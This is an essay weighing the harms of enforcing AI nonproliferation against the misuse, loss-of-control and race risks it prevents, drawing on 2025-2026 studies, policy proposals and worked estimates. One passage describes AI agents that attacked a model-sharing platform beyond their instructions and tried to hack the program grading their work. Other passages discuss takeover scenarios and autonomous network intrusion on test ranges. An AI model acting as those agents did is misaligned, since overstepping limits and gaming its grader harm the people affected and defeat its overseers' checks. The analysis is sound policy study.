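# Weighing the harms of enforcing AI nonproliferation against the risks it prevents

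## What AI nonproliferation is and what has to be weighed

AI nonproliferation means policies meant to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to more states, groups or individuals. The term comes from nuclear policy, in which treaties, export controls and inspections restrict access to enriched uranium and plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart, in which states would keep track of advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, guard trained models against theft, and get AI companies to build in safeguards against malicious users. Enforcing these measures involves tracking chips, entering buildings and dealing with countries that refuse to cooperate. Each of these activities can do harm, and at worst the enforcer gains powers that it abuses or never gives back. Whether enforcement is worth it depends on how those harms compare with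 the danger it removes.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. People measure it in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips, often using the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Most enforcement proposals start from compute because it is physical. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, and most of them sit in large data centres that satellites can pick out, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. But a given level of ability takes less compute each year, and much of the disagreement about nonproliferation comes from this.

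Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and limits on chips do little to stop their use because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A holdout is a state that refuses to join or obey a nonproliferation regime. Chips in its territory can train models that the regime forbids elsewhere.

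The proposals contain four kinds of enforcement:

- Monitoring of devices and data centres: authorities register chips, follow sales and shipments, and check that the machines in a building match what the owner declared.
- On-chip governance: functions in a chip or its firmware (the software closest to the hardware) report on the chip's location or use, or restrict it.
- International inspection: inspectors from other countries or from a joint body verify that a state keeps to the limits it has accepted.
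- Coercion of holdouts: other states put pressure on a country that refuses, with anything from trade restrictions to sabotage and, at the far end, military strikes on data centres.

### Three dangers, three regimes

The dangers that enforcement aims to prevent differ in who causes them, and a regime that suits one can be nearly useless against another.

Misuse means that terrorists or criminals use AI to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Such people are numerous and hard to identify in advance, and threats of retaliation do not reliably deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit what these people can do, whereas they would try to influence the intentions of a rival state. A regime against misuse has to cover everyone who could obtain a dangerous model or the hardware to run it.

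Loss of control means that a very capable AI system pursues aims its operators did not give it and they can no longer stop it. A law-abiding company can cause this, so keeping models away from criminals does not help. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees an early warning in the July 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's software agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes how the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. A related worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. According to the transcript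 in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 that companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. A regime to prevent loss of control has to bind the few developers with the most capable systems, including the careful ones.

The third danger is a destabilising race, in which states hurry to build AI that would let them dominate their rivals, and the rivals consider attacking before it is too late. These states are few and powerful, and they can retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this problem separately from nonproliferation. They expect deterrence to handle it, because any state that tries to gain dominance risks having its project sabotaged. The alternative is an agreement whose members can check on one another.

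*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four broad courses that governments could take. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building AI far more capable than humans in the near future would probably cause human extinction. They rated how much of each danger would remain under each course, and also rated the risk of lock-in, an irreversible harmful outcome such as a global dictatorship.

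| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt, with the means to monitor and restrict AI work | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to build advanced AI first and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

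These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt, and are not based on measurement. The ratings still illustrate that a policy can do well against one danger and badly against others. Barnett and Scher rate the national project as highly as the halt against misuse, but badly on everything else. They rate the halt no better than light regulation on lock-in, so even they do not count a reduced risk of dictatorship among the advantages of strict enforcement.

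### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of nonproliferation target, a distinction that applies across the three dangers. A frontier target concerns only the most capable models at a given time, such as a limit on how many actors can build the computing clusters that train them. These clusters may hold hundreds of thousands of leading chips. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of training the best model rises over time, but the cost of matching any particular past model falls steeply. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

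Toner illustrates what this does to enforcement by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first governments could watch the enrichment plants, but later they would have to track smaller and smaller quantities. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner concludes that permanent nonproliferation is the wrong answer to misuse, and that society should instead prepare its defences during the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

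Toner does not extend the argument to frontier targets. Export controls on chips can plausibly reduce the number of actors with giant clusters, even though they cannot stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement. Toner has also found that many people who publicly argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two in open releases, or better protection of American models against Chinese theft. Such a delay needs far less surveillance than a permanent ban. These advocates often worry about loss of control at least as much as about terrorists.

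However, a frontier target can become a fixed-capability target over time. Suppose governments halt AI development below the level at which they fear losing control. At first this is a frontier target, and only a few data centres matter. But the forbidden level stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls, so the halt gradually takes on all the difficulties of Toner's uranium example. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research before development could safely resume. How long a regime has to last therefore matters as much as how strict it is at the start.

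### Measuring intrusiveness

The intrusiveness of an enforcement measure depends on whom the enforcer watches, what the measure reveals, what the enforcer can then do, and how hard the measure is to undo.

How many people are monitored depends mostly on the target. A frontier target may involve monitoring chip makers and the operators of large data centres, while a fixed-capability target can eventually include anyone with a good graphics card. Measures also vary widely in how much they reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that calculate their position from signal delays to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is precise enough to identify the country but not the street. Camera feeds from inside a data centre reveal more, and access to a company's code reveals more still. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only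 whether the facility complies, though they call this idea speculative.

A measure that reveals little can still confer a great deal of power. A chip that shuts off outside approved countries applies one fixed rule to every owner. But if a chip needs a regularly renewed cryptographic licence to keep working, whoever issues the licences has discretionary control, meaning they could choose to refuse one to a particular company, country or political opponent.

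Reversibility is the easiest of the four to neglect, because a measure that is hard to undo does no extra harm on the day it begins. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, but the files already collected remain. An update can remove a restriction in firmware if the holder of the signing keys agrees to issue one. A restriction built into a chip's circuits lasts as long as the chip.

### The harms to count

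The most obvious harm is economic, and it includes benefits from AI that arrive late or never. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of the halt they recommend. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and if that is even roughly right, a year's delay means more people die. He still wants to go slower, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Some harm has already occurred. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic completely suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

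Most of the people who lose privacy and liberty to enforcement would never have misused AI. These losses are hard to express in money and grow with the number of people monitored, which is why Toner expects a serious long-term regime against misuse to be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

Enforcement against a state can also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and broader hostilities. They think strikes are probably unnecessary but advise building large data centres far from cities in case one happens. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An unrestrained AI race could cause war too, so the risk of war has to be counted on both sides of the comparison.

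The last kind of harm is abuse, which can bring power concentration, a lasting shift of political, military or economic control to a few people or institutions. An enforcer that knows where the world's advanced chips are and can disable them could use that power against domestic opponents or commercial competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on the strongest AI might build an "unshakable totalitarian regime" through surveillance. Enforcement could prevent this by stopping any state from gaining such a monopoly, but it could also lead to it if the enforcer is the only actor left unrestricted.

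### Lock-in and extinction

Barnett and Scher list authoritarian lock-in alongside extinction as a catastrophe. The reason for grouping them is that both would be permanent. After most disasters the survivors rebuild, and their descendants may avoid the same mistake. Extinction leaves nobody to do so, so the loss includes everything that later generations would have done and enjoyed. A dictatorship that nobody could ever end would do similar harm, since it would harm every generation born under it. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, soldiers and officials changed sides, the population revolted or a foreign army arrived. AI surveillance and automated security forces could weaken most of these checks, and a worldwide regime would face no foreign army.

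There are good reasons not to treat lock-in as equal to extinction. People in a locked-in world are alive, and some of those worlds would be much worse than others. A regime that is expected to be permanent also may not last. The leaders of the Third Reich promised that it would last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve. It seems reasonable to give lock-in nearly the same weight as extinction only to the extent that the regime would be both terrible and irreversible, and to count an abusive government that lasts for some decades as a grave but lesser harm. Even with that discount, a small added chance of lock-in can cancel out a small reduction in the chance of extinction. This happens at the break-even abuse probability, which is the added chance of lasting abuse at which enforcement stops being worth it.

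### The calls of 2026

Governments and companies now face this choice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development; the programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stressed that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, outlining a law for frontier developers while rejecting a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and standing by export controls against China. The law would let government or licensed testers block releases and even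 internal training, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, and would require a wait before a much stronger model may help build the next. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far bound itself to 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. Also on 30 November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its four guardrails cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The announcement contains no penalty for countries that stay out. In the United States, legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in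 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January.

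## Estimating how much risk enforcement removes, and for how long

The benefit of enforcement is the harm it prevents, which depends on how likely a disaster would be without it, how long it keeps a dangerous capability from spreading, and what people do with the extra time. These factors differ between biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, so each risk needs its own estimate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and threat into intent and capability. AI mostly changes capability, so keeping it from attackers prevents only the attacks that would succeed because of AI. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If AI doubles that chance, the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and perfect enforcement would remove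 0.1 percentage points. If the chance without AI were 1 in 100, the same doubling would add almost nine percentage points. Estimating how much risk enforcement removes therefore requires knowing how many people are trying and how likely they are to succeed without AI, as well as how much AI helps. Experiments provide little evidence about the first two.

### Evidence on biological misuse

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, without being told which methods or materials to use. Three of the tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless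 virus) model the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%). It also tended to get further through the procedures it did not finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single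 AI model.

Given these numbers, the models of mid-2025 probably did not increase a novice's chances severalfold. They may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

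The trial could overstate or understate the danger. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project, so a terrorist would face obstacles that the participants did not. But the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same models, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is reasonable evidence that AI added little to the risk from untrained individuals in 2025, but weak evidence about experts or about the models of December 2026.

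### Evidence on cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra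 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

This is much stronger evidence of capability than the biology trial, because the models did the whole job themselves. But it doesn't show that they could take down a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

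The step from a hacked company to a catastrophe is longer still, because an attacker would have to do lasting damage to something like a power grid, at many sites at once. The range results don't show how many groups want to do this or how fast operators could restore service, but they do make it harder to argue that a lack of skill will hold attackers back. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

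Any such estimate goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, which amounts to almost sixfold growth in a year. Newer models have since beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Analysts can test their risk estimates by committing to forecasts that could turn out wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* does this with nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen.

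Loss of control is hard to test with a trial of this kind. The cyber ranges are relevant, since a model that can break into a guarded network when told to could also do so without being told to. But whether it would try depends on its aims, which a test of ability cannot establish.

### How long capabilities stay exclusive

Enforcement adds to a delay that already exists. The most capable models are closed-weight, and open-weight models of equal ability arrive some time later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay for each open model as the time from the first day a publicly available closed-weight model had scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

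| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, grew from 64 days at its release to 93 days by 3 December 2026, a month later. The 64-day figure is the better measure of how long defenders had to prepare, because the public could download a model of that ability once Kimi was released. Amazon Ergo's longer lag gave defenders no extra time, because a more capable Chinese model was already free to download when Ergo came out. For the same reason, a ban on open releases that bound only American developers would not have delayed access to Ergo's level of ability.

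Other measurements give similar figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and cites an average lag of four months from the research group Epoch AI. On hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months by mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Small changes in these numbers may not be reliable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of benchmarks cannot fairly compare models from different years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

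The cost of a fixed capability also falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Running models gets cheaper too. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later.

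Limits on chips do not stop developers from training a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. Nobody can recall published weights, but Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

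### The RAND model

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models why controls weaken even when policy stays the same. In the model, an actor acquires a capability if it is worth more to them than it costs. After the first demonstration, the cost falls because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each fall brings in actors who previously found the capability too expensive.

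The regime tolerates access for some of the actors who want the capability and has to stop the rest. As more actors want it, the regime has to stop more of them, and the burden of enforcement grows, including the number of people and devices to monitor. The regime breaks down if it can't sustain this burden.

Sytsma finds that failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions might be these, which are inferred from the mechanism and not listed by Sytsma: the capability keeps getting cheaper, actors whom the regime wants to exclude find it worth the price, and the burden of stopping them outgrows the enforcer's resources. Governments can do little about the general fall in cost, which comes from commercial research around the world. They can raise the price for excluded actors through export controls or rules on renting cloud computing,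 and they can choose enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Sytsma expects such measures to delay the spread of a capability but not to contain it permanently.

Enforcement delays excluded actors for only a limited time because the cost of a capability keeps falling. Suppose it falls tenfold every two years, as it did for GPT-3, and a control multiplies the cost for excluded actors by *m*. An actor with a given budget then has to wait an extra 2 × log₁₀(*m*) years. Doubling the cost delays the actor by about seven months, a tenfold increase by two years, and a hundredfold increase by four. Each further two years therefore requires making the capability ten times as expensive again. The calculation also assumes that the actor trains its own model. If someone else publishes an equivalent open-weight model sooner, the delay ends then.

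### The comparison with cryptography

The United States has tried to contain software before. It restricted exports of encryption programs, proposed compulsory backdoors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of the RSA encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have generally fared far worse than those on physical goods.

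The history of encryption fits Sytsma's model well. Encryption once needed expensive machines, but it became impossible to contain when any home computer could run it and the internet could carry it across borders. Published model weights are in much the same position. Frontier training is less comparable because it still requires huge numbers of chips, which a state can find and count.

The failure of AI controls could also do more harm than the failure of encryption controls did. Encryption mainly protects people, and online banking and shopping came to depend on it, so the public gained when the controls collapsed. If the technology had mainly helped people break into bank accounts, the same collapse would have been a disaster. So although the episode is good evidence that controls on cheap software fail, it doesn't show that their failure is harmless.

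### What a delay is worth

If controls only delay proliferation, their value depends on what happens during the delay. Toner's case for adaptation buffers rests on this point. When a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders learn what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare. Against hacking, Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. Toner offers these as sketches and disclaims expertise in either field.

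Delaying the release of new capabilities lengthens the buffer, and Toner supports limited efforts of this kind. Forecasting a capability before it arrives also lengthens the buffer, because work can start earlier. Toner judged in 2025 that models able to help novices create known pathogens were already foreseeable, and that preparations should begin. Forecasting matters more now that the lag can be as short as 64 days. Software companies can fix many flaws in two months, but re-equipping a country's hospitals or developing a new class of vaccine takes longer.

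A small example shows how much depends on the preparations. Suppose that once a capability is widely available, there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Enforcement can delay wide availability by one year, with no risk during that year. Defences take a year to build and then halve the yearly risk.

| Policy | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| No delay, no defences | 18.3% |
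| One-year delay, no defences | 16.6% |
| No delay, defences ready after a year | 10.5% |
| One-year delay, defences ready when it ends | 8.6% |

The delay alone removes less than two percentage points of risk, because it postpones the danger by a year and leaves every later year as risky as before. Delay and defences together remove almost ten points, but building the defences without any delay already removes nearly eight. Enforcement is therefore better compared with investment in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, than with doing nothing. Comparing it with doing nothing credits it with benefits that governments could have had without the surveillance.

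The result changes if the period right after release is unusually dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the first year is 10%, because attackers have a new tool and nobody has prepared. The remaining risk is then 17.8% with defences alone and still 8.6% with defences and a delay, so the delay lowers the risk by about nine percentage points. The case for a short period of enforcement is thus strongest when effective defences are possible and governments are building them, but the defences will not be ready in time.

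### Resilience in practice

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between measures that avoid harmful use, measures that defend against it, and measures that remedy the damage. For terrorist hacking of infrastructure, avoidance includes agreements to bring attackers to justice, defence includes AI tools that protect networks, and remedy includes spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. None of these measures depends on stopping the spread of AI, so they keep working after controls have failed. They also don't restrict legitimate users, whereas removing a model's knowledge of virology might stop a terrorist but would hinder students and scientists too.

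Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of computer security. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years. Governments did not ban them, and defenders who adopted them had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. But they think nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most, and they would require strong justification for the extraordinary government powers needed to seek a longer one. They also warn that relying on controls alone would leave society exposed if a breakthrough suddenly made models cheaper to train.

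In their view, governments neglect resilience because it is hard to organise. Legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to act, whereas restricting a few AI companies takes only an executive order. This somewhat weakens the case for resilience, because a fair comparison has to judge both policies as governments would actually carry them out. If a government is unlikely to build the defences, the lower rows of the table are not available to it, with or without a delay.

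### Where adaptation may fail

Some threats may favour the attacker however long society prepares. Someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it, produce a vaccine and distribute it to millions of people. Some people argue that defenders can stay ahead because they will always have better AI than terrorists, and Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. A better model may design a vaccine in days, but factories and clinics still need time to make and deliver it.

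If defences cannot lower the risk from such a threat, a one-year delay achieves little. Only indefinite enforcement would help, and its burden would grow as Sytsma describes. Sytsma recommends concentrating instead on the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, because these may stay scarce after the models are widespread. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures also involve some monitoring, but of far fewer people than trying to track every copy of a model.

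Toner accepts that adaptation is much less promising against loss of control than against misuse, because humanity has long experience of powerful tools in bad hands but none of machines more capable than itself. But Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI. Society might notice a slow shift and reverse it, but there may be no chance to recover from a fast takeover. Toner also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years.

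For loss of control, the counterpart to building defences is research on keeping AI systems under human control, and Amodei wants an extra year or two for that research. The time available depends on how far the leading developers are ahead of rivals who would not slow down, and on whether a frontier target can bind those rivals too. The lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to it, because the danger may come first from a private model inside a careful company.

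## Working out how many devices and people must be monitored

The number of people an enforcer has to watch depends on the smallest amount of hardware that can train or run a forbidden model. If training takes a building full of chips, the enforcer can monitor just a few companies, but if a gaming computer is enough, it has to monitor everyone who owns one. As compute needs fall, a regime that begins by monitoring a few companies can end up monitoring private homes without any change in its aim.

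### From data centres to private computers

Authorities can monitor AI hardware from outside the chip, through the people who own it, rent it out or use it. The narrowest such measure is reporting by large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much compute they use for training. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so five reports would cover most of it. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time. The other 29% is therefore about 4.6 million, probably more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined.

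Many developers rent their chips, so a report from the owner of the building that houses them does not show who is behind a training run. Identity checks would fill this gap by requiring cloud providers to establish who a customer is before renting out more than a set amount of compute, much as banks do when someone opens an account. Customers could get around the limit by splitting one job among several providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions the name "structured training" for this, by analogy with similar evasion in finance. To catch it, providers would have to pool their customer records or check much smaller customers, and either measure would put more law-abiding people on record.

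A register of chip owners would cover hardware outside reporting data centres and commercial clouds. It would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. New chips are easy to include because one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*), and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant plants. Chips already sold are harder to find, and smuggled ones may have no paperwork. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore proposes restricting small buyers' direct purchases and steering these buyers towards renting from the cloud. This would keep the hardware where governments can find it, but a university laboratory that would have owned its chips would then depend on a provider that could refuse to serve it.

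The register does not cover gaming computers or copies of open-weight models. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic that indicates a training run spread over many small clusters, but concedes that competent adversaries might disguise it. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because their users don't need to train anything. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A government could order websites to stop hosting a model and demand their download records, but it would have to search people's computers to find the private copies.

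The measures give very different answers to the four questions about intrusiveness.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it reveals | What the enforcer can then do | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre reporting | Operators of large sites | Locations, numbers of chips, size of training runs | Inspect a site, fine its operator or order a run to stop | Easy to repeal, though trade secrets in old reports may already have leaked |
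| Cloud customer checks | Everyone who rents more than the limit | Names and amounts of use | Make providers refuse a customer | Easy to repeal, but the customer files remain |
| Chip register | Every owner of an AI chip, including universities and small firms | Who has which chips, and where | Block sales and seize chips | Harder, because a list of owners stays useful for as long as the chips work |
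| Monitoring of consumer devices and open-weight models | Gamers, hobbyists and anyone who downloads or hosts a model | Internet traffic, downloads, the contents of private disks | Search homes and prosecute possession | Hardest, because the police powers and interception equipment have many other uses |

Most of the harm to privacy comes from the last measure. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the organisations that buy them already keep records for tax and insurance. A person who plays games or runs a chatbot at home has no such dealings with the state. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls. They also warn that even the mildest measure, monitoring large sites, can leak commercial and strategic secrets.

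### How falling compute needs widen the reach

Suppose a dangerous capability requires a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer wants to finish in three months. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and three months contain about 7.9 million seconds, so each chip performs roughly 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, the same capability needs about 130 chips after five years and about 15 after seven.

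The number of places where the run could happen grows just as quickly. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could form at most 500 clusters of 32,000 chips, but over 120,000 clusters of 130 or about a million clusters of 15. The real numbers are lower because most chips are in a few very large sites, but the stock is growing. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A forecast quoted in the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly* predicts that the number of AI chips in data centres will rise from about 20 million in 2026 to 200 million by the end of 2028.

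The example understates the enforcer's task in one respect, because it assumes that the developer is in a hurry. A group willing to wait a year needs only a quarter as many chips, about 33 instead of 130 after five years.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with the threefold gain in efficiency, this makes training 3.9 times cheaper each year and about 900 times cheaper after five years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a similar CNAS figure, a roughly 1,000-fold fall in cost over five years. On that trend, matching the best 2024 model in 2029 would cost about as much as a family car.

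### How fast compute needs fall

Published estimates of the yearly fall differ widely. The newest, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four earlier studies and estimates a 2.5-fold fall a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. Half of the weight goes to a study of the compute needed to run models, whereas the example concerns training. But the pooled study that measured the training of language models found a halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which is reasonably close to the threefold assumption. The assumption also lies within the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

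Other estimates are much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The guess includes the later stages of training, which most studies leave out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute, and finds that this compute halves every two months. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a slower rate, only 1.6-fold a year, when training data and model size stay fixed.

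The table applies these rates to the run of 32,000 chips. Its last column uses 16 chips because a treaty proposed by MIRI researchers would require monitoring of all clusters of that size or larger.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after five years | Chips after seven years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*) | 3,000 | 1,200 | 16 |
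| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 320 | 50 | 8.3 |
| 3-fold (the example) | 130 | 15 | 6.9 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | Less than one | Less than one | 3.3 |
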